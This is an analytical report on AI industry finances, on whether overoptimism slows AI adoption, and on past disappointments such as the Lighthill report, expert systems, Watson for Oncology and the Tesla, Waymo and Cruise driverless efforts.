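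The $108 billion also leaves out some real sales. Other businesses rent AI computing directly from cloud companies, and Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products. Meta may earn its money back through better-targeted advertising that nobody will label as AI revenue. The true total is therefore higher than $108 billion, but no company publishes the figures needed to work out how much higher.

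### What customers' payments leave open

Willingness to pay is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score or a count of people who have tried a chatbot. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September, up from 950 a year earlier, according to Tully. Usage charges make up 79% of the company's revenue and subscriptions 21%, so most of the money can't come from subscribers who forgot to cancel.

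Customers have also quickly increased their spending after their first purchases. Anthropic reports *net revenue retention* of about 900%, which means roughly that for every $100 a group of customers spent in the earlier period, the same group now spends $900, counting those who left as zero. This is strong evidence that companies aren't just trying AI once and giving up. But many firms were just starting to use agents during this period, and a firm can expand from a small trial to a full rollout only once. Renewals over the next two years will be better evidence of whether use lasts.

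Payments are much weaker evidence of what customers get in return. Firms may buy AI to find out whether it helps, or because their competitors have it. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no change in productivity so far. When customers pay by usage, failed attempts also add to revenue. If one agent completes a task on the first attempt for $2 and another succeeds only on the fifth, for $10 in total, the less reliable agent brings in five times the revenue. Rising sales can therefore reflect better agents, more tasks or more failed attempts.

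Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated, with about a quarter coming from its five largest customers. Some buyers of AI models are themselves AI companies, such as Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts. If a company like that sells its product below cost, its investors are covering part of what it spends on models. Buyers can also leave easily. Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began to compete with it.

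The hardest thing to judge is how much customers would buy at prices that covered all costs. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so in one sense its customers paid less than half of its costs. But some of those costs were for training future models, so the total doesn't show that OpenAI sold its current services at a loss. Without separate figures for the cost of running its current models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it subsidizes customers, or by how much.

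Low prices can also have causes other than subsidies. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Those reductions probably reflect both technical progress and competition. Cheaper computing and more efficient models may have made them possible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts", and Anthropic may have been responding to those.

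### The same accounts read by a sceptic and an optimist

A sceptic could point to OpenAI, whose adjusted loss grew in a single quarter even though it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.25 of extra costs. If that continued, the total loss would keep growing, and the loss per dollar of revenue would fall towards 25 cents but never reach zero. According to Blake, OpenAI projects that it will use up about $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030.

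The sceptic would not be impressed by Anthropic's cash either, because the company has committed to about $901 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. Tully found that 70% of its largest contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Revenue per dollar of computing also fell, from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third.

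An optimist would attribute the fall to too much demand. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it spent $5 billion on computing at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. If long-term capacity had been even 20% cheaper, Anthropic would have saved $1 billion and made an operating profit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company already profitable and points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Few firms have used so little of their investors' money while increasing quarterly sales twelvefold in a year.

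The optimist can also explain the low value of signed contracts. Most customers pay as they go, so the $13.8 billion in contracts is a poor guide to how much they will buy. According to OpenAI's president, the company's business division doubled its sales in the third quarter and now provides more than half of revenue. Businesses are more likely than consumers to notice if a tool isn't worth the money.

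The optimist has the better case on whether AI is useful enough to sell, because Anthropic's accounts are hard to square with the claim that leading AI models can't bring in more cash than it takes to run the company. But there is a stronger case for the sceptic's doubt that sales will grow fast enough to pay for what the companies have ordered, since one very good year doesn't guarantee the next four.

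Anthropic's commitments make that second question fairly easy to check. About $452 billion of them fall due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. If computing keeps taking 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic needs revenue to average about $183 billion a year until then, a little over twice October's annualised figure. Even if its models work very well, it could miss that target if rivals offered the same thing for less.

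## How can overoptimism about general capabilities slow deployment?

Firms that expect too much of AI can end up using less of it. Some try to replace a whole team when a narrower tool would have worked, and give up when the project fails. Others put off buying a useful tool because they think a much better one is coming. People who were promised an expert may also abandon a tool after its first obvious mistakes. Good evidence supports parts of each explanation, but overoptimism also persuades firms to try AI, so nobody has shown that it slows deployment on balance.

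### Replacing a team when a narrower tool would work

Suppose an online retailer gets 10,000 customer enquiries a day, of which 7,000 are routine and 3,000 are disputes. An employee costs $5 per enquiry and gets 95% of enquiries right. An AI system costs 50 cents per enquiry and gets 98% of the routine enquiries right, but only 60% of the disputes. Each mistake costs the retailer $60 in refunds and lost customers.

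| Who answers | Cost of answering | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees answer everything | $50,000 | 500 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| AI answers everything | $5,000 | 1,340 | $80,400 | $85,400 |
| AI answers routine enquiries, employees answer disputes | $18,500 | 290 | $17,400 | $35,900 |

A retail executive who thinks AI can handle all of customer service will lose money and may decide that AI doesn't work there, although the same system could have cut costs by more than half. But the failure delays deployment only if the retailer goes back to using employees for everything. If it keeps the AI for routine enquiries, it has learned something useful from the loss.

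For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of building AI models. They most often blamed failed projects on misunderstandings about what problem the AI was meant to solve. For example, a manager might ask for a model that sets prices without saying whether it should maximise sales or profit margins.

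According to *AI Apocalypse*, a trade blog post that quotes RAND's study at length, many executives had inflated expectations formed from sales pitches and impressive demonstrations. They underestimated how long projects would take and often dropped them too early for the work to show any value. RAND advised committing each team to one specific problem for at least a year.

These interviews make this explanation plausible but can't show how common the problem is. They were about why projects fail, so we don't know whether the leaders of successful projects had equally inflated hopes. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, who may be quicker to blame leaders. Poor data and weak infrastructure also caused projects to fail, and would have done so even with realistic leaders. The often-repeated claim that more than 80% of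 AI projects fail comes from what RAND called "some estimates", not from RAND's own measurements.

More recent surveys do show that firms abandon many AI projects. S&P Global found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. In an IBM survey covered by Fortune (2025), only one project in four delivered its expected return. Gartner, a consulting firm, had forecast that companies would drop at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, according to MSOE's *Why AI Projects Fail*.

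A high abandonment rate isn't necessarily bad, since a firm that starts ten cheap experiments and keeps the best three may be doing the right thing. The surveys also don't show that overambition is the cause. PYMNTS (2026) found that the most common difficulties had similar shares, with data quality first. A mismatch between business and technology, the difficulty closest to what RAND's interviewees described, got 11%.

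Disappointment doesn't seem to have made firms give up on AI, either. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* covers more than 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, most of whom plan to raise their AI budgets over the next three years despite uneven results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, essentially the same share as a year earlier, yet most expected to invest more. Larger budgets don't guarantee more use, but they are hard to reconcile with a general retreat from AI.

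### The claim that 95% of pilots brought no return

The most widely quoted figure on failed projects comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project. Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune, in *MIT report*, that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. Virtualization Review (2025) reported in *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* that 95% of *organisations* were seeing no business return.

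The confusion starts in the original, whose summary first gives 95% as the share of organisations "getting zero return", then gives 5% as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", with most of the rest having no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saves $200,000 a year produces neither zero return nor millions in value. A firm that never measured its savings would also count as having no measurable effect, whether or not the AI helped.

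The researchers reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. On custom or task-specific tools, they reported that 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 5% is therefore a share of *all* the organisations, including those that never tried. Among those that ran a pilot, the success rate was

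5 / 20 = 25%

which matches IBM's one in four. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 40% of organisations using them successfully.

Even the 5% is very imprecise. If it came from the 52 interviews, it would represent two or three organisations, and three out of 52 is compatible with a true share between about 1% and 16%. The MIT project also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and its report recommended tools that learn from feedback, so the project had some interest in finding that existing tools fall short.

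Other evidence from the same year was more favorable. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025), executives said AI was delivering positive results, although Stefano Puntoni, who presented the findings, advised taking such self-reports "with a pinch of salt". Most custom pilots in early 2025 probably still fell short of what their owners wanted.

We can infer little about overoptimism from that conclusion. Estrada reports that tools bought from specialist suppliers did better than those that firms built themselves. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, the engineering professor Arvind Karunakaran attributes the problems with in-house projects to early dealings between developers and other employees. A firm could have realistic views about AI and still handle those dealings badly.

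### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that tried to replace too many people. According to Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI*, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig" in 2023, and it stopped hiring that year. Early in 2024, Klarna said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", and Klarna began recruiting people again.

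Klarna had never relied on AI alone, though many accounts treat its hiring of human agents as a retreat from AI. heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that several thousand human agents were still answering customers. They worked for outside firms, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped its new remote workers would eventually replace them. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* suggests that Klarna may have brought the work in-house partly to save money.

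Klarna also kept using the AI assistant. By early 2026 it was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, up about a fifth from 700 in 2024. Growth may have slowed after the fast start because the assistant had already taken the simple conversations, leaving the harder ones. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Shared among 700 agents, that is about 150 each per working day, or one every three minutes, so many of them must have been short and simple.

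Siemiatkowski's explanation of the assistant's success also sounds less radical than his publicity. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, he credits clear instructions, good documentation and improvements to existing processes.

Klarna's overoptimism seems to have reduced quality somewhat, but it is hard to argue that it slowed deployment, since a more cautious company might have spent 2024 running a small pilot. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer example of misjudged replacement. In 2025 it announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and reversed them after the staff union said that calls were increasing. Both cases are well known because the companies had boasted or had to apologise in public. A firm that quietly cancelled a project and never tried again would be much better evidence that overoptimism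 slows deployment, but such firms have no reason to disclose what happened.

### Waiting for a better version

Firms can also delay adoption when no project has failed. In a 1976 essay, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that firms decide whether to adopt a technology partly by what they expect it to become. Refusing to buy may look irrational if we assume the technology will stay the same, but sensible if it is about to improve. Early versions often have faults, and a firm that buys one may soon own an obsolete machine. Paul David concluded in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that government policies promising faster innovation can delay the use of existing technology.

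Consider a firm that plans three years ahead. Installing an AI tool costs 1.0, and today's tool saves 0.6 a year, so installing it now brings a net gain of

3 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.8

The firm expects next year's tool to save 1.5 a year. Waiting leaves only two years to use it, but the expected gain is much larger:

2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0

So the firm waits. If next year's tool turns out to save only 0.7 a year, the firm gains

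2 × 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.4

which is half of what it would have gained by starting at once.

The firm was right to wait if its expectation was correct. Waiting is better whenever next year's tool saves more than 0.9 a year. It can make sense even for a firm that doubts the forecast. If the tool will save either 1.5 or 0.7 a year, waiting is better on average as long as the chance of 1.5 is above 25%. An outsider who sees a firm delay therefore can't conclude that it was too optimistic.

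The loss grows if the firm keeps making the same mistake. After a year, it could install the 0.7 tool and gain 0.4. But if it still believes that the 1.5 tool is one year away, it expects to gain 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 by waiting again, so it waits. If the third year's tool saves only 0.8, that is less than the cost of 1.0, and the firm gains nothing. Predictions that AGI will arrive "within a year", repeated every year, could have this effect on anyone who believed them.

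Some historical evidence suggests that firms adopt a technology later when they expect it to improve. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Hoppe (2002) describes the basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel that dates from 1949. No major American steelmaker adopted it until 1964, and it reached 80% of the country's steel capacity only in 1980. In one of the models Hoppe surveys, such lags occur because firms wait for a new technology to mature.

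Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's argument more directly. He studied makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, which attaches components directly to the board's surface. Uncertainty about future progress made firms less likely to adopt the current version. Firms with more skill and knowledge were also slower to adopt, perhaps because they could learn more by waiting. This supports Rosenberg, but it doesn't show that the firms' expectations were too high, since some of them may have judged the next version correctly.

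For AI, the evidence is much thinner. Innovation Vista's *Patience-Flavored AI Paralysis May Kill Your Company* says that for about three years mid-sized firms had good reason to wait, given the hype, expensive failures and immature tools. But this is a consultancy's opinion, and the firms it describes seem to have distrusted the hype. Kobie, in *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, reports that nearly two thirds of surveyed firms did not expect to use AI within six months. They may have been waiting for something better, or they may have had no interest. When the US Census Bureau asked firms in an earlier survey why they had no plans to use AI, the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their business.

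Rosenberg's argument also applies less strongly to AI than to steel furnaces, because a firm can often start now and upgrade later. In the example, suppose the firm installs today's tool and pays c to move to the 1.5 tool after a year. Its gain is

0.6 + 2 × 1.5 − 1.0 − c = 2.6 − c

This beats waiting whenever c is below 0.6, even if the optimistic forecast is exactly right. Firms rent AI models, and much of the cost of installing them comes from cleaning up records, connecting systems and training staff. Most of that work should still be useful when a better model comes out. Waiting makes more sense if the firm would have to build elaborate software to work around one model's weaknesses and then throw it away.

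*Technological Expectations And The Diffusion Of 'Intermediate' Technologies* points out that expectations affect which technology firms adopt, as well as whether they adopt one. Some suppliers deliberately stay behind the frontier to make adoption cheaper, and a firm that expects rapid change may prefer their tools to either the newest one or none at all.

### Losing trust after visible errors

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished several ways people handle automation badly. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, as when a pilot fails to monitor an autopilot. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, as when an operator ignores a warning system after too many false alarms. Overoptimism could lead to misuse and then disuse if people trust a system too much at first and then, after a bad mistake, too little.

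Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments on this in 2015. They asked people to predict either how well business students would do, from their applications, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. On the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

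Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next predictions or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had watched it do better than the person. Seeing a person make larger mistakes reduced their confidence in people much less. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this *algorithm aversion*.

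Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can reduce this aversion. In later experiments by the same researchers, about a third of participants chose to use a model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one slightly. The aversion also isn't universal. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, at least when they hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

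There are good reasons to think that exaggerated claims make the loss of trust worse, though none of the above establishes it. Suppose a supplier says its tool is right 99% of the time. A customer thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true and a 10% chance that the tool is right only 80% of the time. A wrong answer is 20 times as likely if the tool is right 80% of the time as if it is right 99% of the time, so one error should lower the customer's confidence in the claim from 90% to 31%. If the supplier had claimed 90% accuracy and the customer had been just as sure of it, the same error would have lowered that confidence only to 82%. After the error, the customer would expect the tool to be right 86% of the time given the bolder claim, and 88% given the more modest one. A sharp loss of trust can therefore be a reasonable response to a broken promise and need not involve any bias against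 algorithms.

Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested something close to this in 2020. They gave people a chatbot secretly controlled by human operators and varied only how they described it. People whose description suggested high competence rated the chatbot worse after using it, although it performed equally well in both groups. In another of their experiments, people who had not yet used the chatbot were more eager to try it when it sounded more competent. These results are the closest evidence there is to a direct test of hype, and they suggest that hype attracts more users but keeps fewer of them.

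Confident mistakes seem especially damaging. In a 2023 study by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues, people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. After the system gave a few wrong answers with high confidence, people trusted it less, made worse bets and regained their trust only slowly.

At work, however, lower trust hasn't meant less use. In Stack Overflow's annual survey of software developers, the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use these tools rose from 76% to 84%. Many of them had probably learned to check the output, which is what a supplier of an imperfect tool should want. Developers in METR's first trial showed the opposite of algorithm aversion, believing that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

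Customers may be less forgiving than developers, because they rarely choose the tool or learn its weaknesses. CX Dive cites a survey by Verint in which more than two thirds of customers reported a bad experience with a chatbot, most often because it couldn't answer their questions. Verint sells customer service software, so it benefits when firms worry about this. But bad chatbots probably make customers more reluctant to use good ones, and Klarna now promises that customers can talk to a person if they want to.

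### Optimism that pays for experiments

Overoptimism may also speed up deployment. Investors who expect too much fund data centres and new products, and they may subsidise prices. Ordinary firms can benefit from this without sharing the investors' beliefs. The benefit may not last if the funding stops, as it did after earlier AI booms.

Optimistic firms also produce information for everyone else. Hoppe describes a model in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the others how good it is. Every firm would like another to go first, so they may never adopt the technology, even if it works. An overconfident firm solves this problem by going first. Klarna's competitors, for example, could learn from its mistakes without having to make them.

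Firms that expect too little, meanwhile, can miss out on a good tool for a long time. In another model that Hoppe describes, by Richard Jensen, a firm doesn't know whether a new technology is profitable, and it updates its belief as reports come in:

p = 1 / [1 + (θ₀/θ₁)ᵏ × ((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ₁))ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (1 − g)/g]

Here g is the firm's initial belief that the technology is profitable, n is the number of reports, and k is the number of favourable ones. A profitable technology gets a favourable report with probability θ₁ and an unprofitable one with probability θ₀. The firm adopts the technology once p reaches a threshold.

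Suppose that θ₁ is 0.8, θ₀ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.7. Two firms see the same four reports, three of them favourable. An optimistic firm's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so it adopts. A sceptical firm's belief rises from 0.2 to only 0.4, so it keeps waiting. Two more favourable reports would persuade it to adopt. But if reports cost money, the sceptical firm may stop collecting them and permanently reject a profitable technology.

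Many firms may be in the sceptical firm's position. Those that told the Census Bureau that AI didn't apply to their business may be right, but they included businesses that send invoices and answer emails, and AI can help with both. Experience also goes out of date quickly. On METR's figures, time horizons now grow about tenfold in a year, so a manager who tried an agent in late 2025 and gave up doesn't know much about what agents can do today. Forecasters who follow AI for a living have underestimated it since early 2025, and busy managers probably haven't done much better.

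There is less evidence that correcting people's expectations would change what they do. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations and told a random group of them how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs but had little effect on how many used ChatGPT. Employers' restrictions and a lack of training were often obstacles. If beliefs matter this little, excessive optimism or pessimism explains little about how fast AI spreads. But executives' beliefs may matter more, because executives decide on the restrictions and the training.

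The underuse argument seems stronger for firms that have never seriously tried AI, while the overoptimism argument seems stronger for firms planning to replace whole teams. The first group is probably larger, since most American businesses still report not using AI. Too little optimism may therefore be the bigger obstacle to AI use overall currently, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured the two effects on the same scale.

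### A study that could measure the net effect

Researchers have shown that people abandon an accurate algorithm after seeing it err, that high expectations can lower people's opinion of a system, and that firms hold back when they are unsure about future improvements. They haven't shown that inflated expectations of AI lead a firm to use less of it two years later than accurate expectations would have. A simple comparison of firms with high and low expectations wouldn't show whether this happens, because those firms also differ in many other ways, such as size and technical skill.

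A randomised trial could test whether overoptimism slows deployment. A supplier of AI tools might recruit 700 firms that are considering a purchase, then give half of them its usual sales material and the other half the same material plus the tool's measured success rate on each kind of task. Within each group, the supplier could also randomly ask half the firms to start with one narrow task and let the rest choose their own scope. The supplier would not have to lie to any firm, because firms already get the usual sales material.

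The researchers would record what each firm expected at the start, then measure after one and two years how many hours of work involved AI, how good the results were, and whether firms that had given up tried again. They would have to count the firms that never bought anything, because accurate success rates might discourage some firms from buying. With about 350 firms in each half, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of firms using AI regularly.

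Such a trial would still not measure optimism's effect on the whole market, because both groups would pay the same prices and use models funded by the same optimistic investors. Offering a discount to randomly chosen firms would help, because it would show how much use rises when prices fall. Estimating how much investors' optimism has lowered prices would still require cost figures that AI companies don't publish.

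## What happened when earlier expectations of AI were disappointed?

AI researchers lost a lot of funding when earlier expectations were disappointed, but there is little evidence that the disappointment held back technology that was ready for use. Four well-known cases are British AI research in the 1970s, expert systems in the 1980s, IBM's Watson for Oncology, and driverless cars. In each case the problem was much harder than the technology's promoters had said, which explains most of the delay. Overoptimism probably added to the delay at Tesla, and it wasted time and money in cancer care.

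### The Lighthill report

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Programs of the time could prove simple theorems and play a decent game of draughts. By 1973 Donald Michie's group at the University of Edinburgh had built Freddy, a robot that could find the parts of a toy car in a heap and put them together.

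Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic AI, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In his 1973 report, he supported automation for particular purposes and computer models of the brain, but he saw little value in the general-purpose robots meant to connect the two. He wrote that no part of AI had produced the "major impact" that had been promised.

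His main technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that plans by trying every sequence of actions soon has too many to try as plans get longer. With ten possible actions at each step, a three-step plan has 1,000 possible sequences and a 15-step plan has 10¹⁵. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take a thousandth of a second to check all the three-step sequences and about 32 years to check all the 15-step ones. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

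The Council cut its support, and within a few years only a handful of British universities still did much AI research. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, found it hard to get funding in Britain and moved to the United States. Work on logic programming survived, and Edinburgh researchers produced a widely used version of the language Prolog. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the government launched the £350 million Alvey programme in response to a Japanese project.

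Lighthill judged AI against its promises, so the promises did some damage. But the historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that the Council had steered the review from the start, and that Lighthill had always thought the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He might have been just as hard on AI even if researchers had promised less. He was also right that the methods of the time would not scale up. The cuts probably set British research back by years, but they can't have delayed many products, because hardly any were close to working. Edinburgh lost its robotics group, though it might never have had one without the optimism of the 1960s.

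### Expert systems

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, such as a rule that an order with a certain disk drive also needs a certain cable. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using one called XCON in 1980 to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders, and by one estimate it saved the company $25 million a year.

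XCON did a narrow job well, but companies and governments came to expect much more. Start-ups promised software that would capture the knowledge of doctors and bankers. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. DARPA, the American military's research agency, responded with a programme that cost about $1 billion over a decade. One of its aims was a driverless army vehicle.

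The rules in expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain. Digital had to change roughly 40% of the rules in its XCON expert system every year as its products changed, and expert systems often failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI software, collapsed because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and just as fast. DARPA cut much of its AI funding around the same time, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting its most ambitious goals.

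The best evidence on why firms stopped using expert systems comes from Grandon Gill, who traced almost 100 early commercial systems and reported in 1995 that only about a third were still in active use. Most of the others fell out of use because users hadn't accepted them, the developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because they had failed technically or lost money. Inflated hopes may have contributed to some of this, but a firm will probably lose its system if the only person who can write its rules resigns, even if its executives' expectations were realistic.

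Useful rule-based software survived the collapse. Banks and insurers still use it to approve routine applications, though they rarely call it AI. In 1991 the American military used an AI planning program called DART to schedule transport for the Gulf War, and DARPA later said this had repaid 30 years of its spending on AI. The disappointment seems to have hurt research budgets and the reputation of the term "AI" more than the use of working systems. XCON came before the boom, so it would probably have existed anyway, but fewer companies would have tried to copy it.

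### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on Watson for Oncology, a version that would read a patient's records and recommend treatment. IBM told hospitals around the world that the system would give them the expertise of a leading cancer centre.

Winning a quiz requires finding recorded facts, but choosing a cancer treatment also requires judgement about incomplete records and changing evidence. Sloan Kettering's doctors trained IBM's Watson largely on invented cases and their own preferences, so it couldn't discover better treatments from the outcomes of millions of patients, as many people had imagined it would.

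Studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors, and none showed that patients lived longer when it was used. At a hospital in India, it agreed in 93% of breast cancer cases. In a Chinese study, agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer. Agreement is a poor measure of quality because a tool that always agrees with the doctor adds nothing, and disagreement may only mean that the tool is following American guidelines.

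In 2018 the news site STAT reported that IBM's Watson for Oncology had made "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, citing internal IBM documents. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already shelved a separate Watson project after spending $62 million on it. Its doctors had never used the tool to treat patients, and it didn't work with the hospital's new records system. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

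A Watson tool for matching patients to clinical trials did better. IBM reported that enrolment in breast cancer trials at the Mayo Clinic rose by 80% after the clinic started using the tool, though the clinic had also assigned staff to screen patients. Matching is a narrower job, and a doctor can easily check each suggestion.

Of the four cases, this one has the clearest link between overoptimism and waste. IBM could have started with clinical trials and spared hospitals years of work on treatment recommendations. But IBM never had a good treatment adviser, so the failure didn't deprive patients of one. It also doesn't seem to have discouraged hospitals from using AI in general, since they went on to buy hundreds of tools for radiology.

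### Cars that drive anywhere

In 2016 Elon Musk said that every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving, and that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In 2018 Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day.

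These promises followed real progress. In 2005 a Stanford University car won a DARPA race by driving itself across 132 miles of desert, and by the mid-2010s experimental cars could drive for hours on good roads. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022, suggests that many engineers misjudged the remaining work because researchers were used to calling a problem solved once test scores were good. That habit came from areas like advertising, where machine learning had mostly succeeded and where mistakes do little harm. Engineers in other fields expect five or ten years to pass between a working prototype and a mass-market product.

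Proving that a car is safe also takes a huge amount of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

n = −ln(0.05)/r

Here r is the death rate with human drivers, which they put at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and a major change to the software could make some of the earlier miles irrelevant. Changing expectations would not have removed this obstacle, although optimistic investors could pay for a larger fleet.

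Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation, which assumes no deaths, no longer applies to them, because at least one person has died in a crash in which another driver hit a Waymo car. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates can show sooner whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 57 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

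### Starting with mapped areas

Waymo limits its service to areas it has mapped in detail. Its cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the map works like a memory, so the car's computer is free to process whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. A separate safety system checks every path the car plans to take.

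Tesla tried to go straight to cars that could drive on any road using cameras and no detailed maps. It sold customers a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which they had to supervise, and said software updates would eventually make supervision unnecessary. Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo calls this route a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so its opinion should carry somewhat less weight.

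A robotaxi company like Waymo can start service before its cars are fully reliable, because it can keep staff on call and a depot nearby. According to the regulator's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September, or about once every 206 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A company that sells cars to drive themselves anywhere would need similar support on every road in the country, or far more reliable cars.

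Tesla also eventually began with limited areas. It launched a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars, and Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August 2026 that the fleet seemed to be running without them. Tesla has not yet fulfilled its older promise of unsupervised driving in customers' own cars. In October, it said this would happen the following year, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. In December, Musk conceded that the computer Tesla introduced in 2019 has only an eighth of the current one's memory bandwidth, and Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, concludes that cars with that computer will never drive unsupervised.

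If Tesla had expected general self-driving to take 15 years, it might have opened a limited taxi service much sooner. Of the four cases, this is the most plausible example of overoptimism delaying something useful. But Tesla's supervised system brought in money and driving data, which may have helped the company expand its taxi fleet quickly once it started. Waymo chose the narrower goal early and still took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, so Tesla's ambition doesn't explain all of its delay.

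### Cruise

General Motors told investors in 2021 that Cruise, its driverless taxi company, could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, misclassified the collision, and tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

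Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business and moved the technology into driver assistance.

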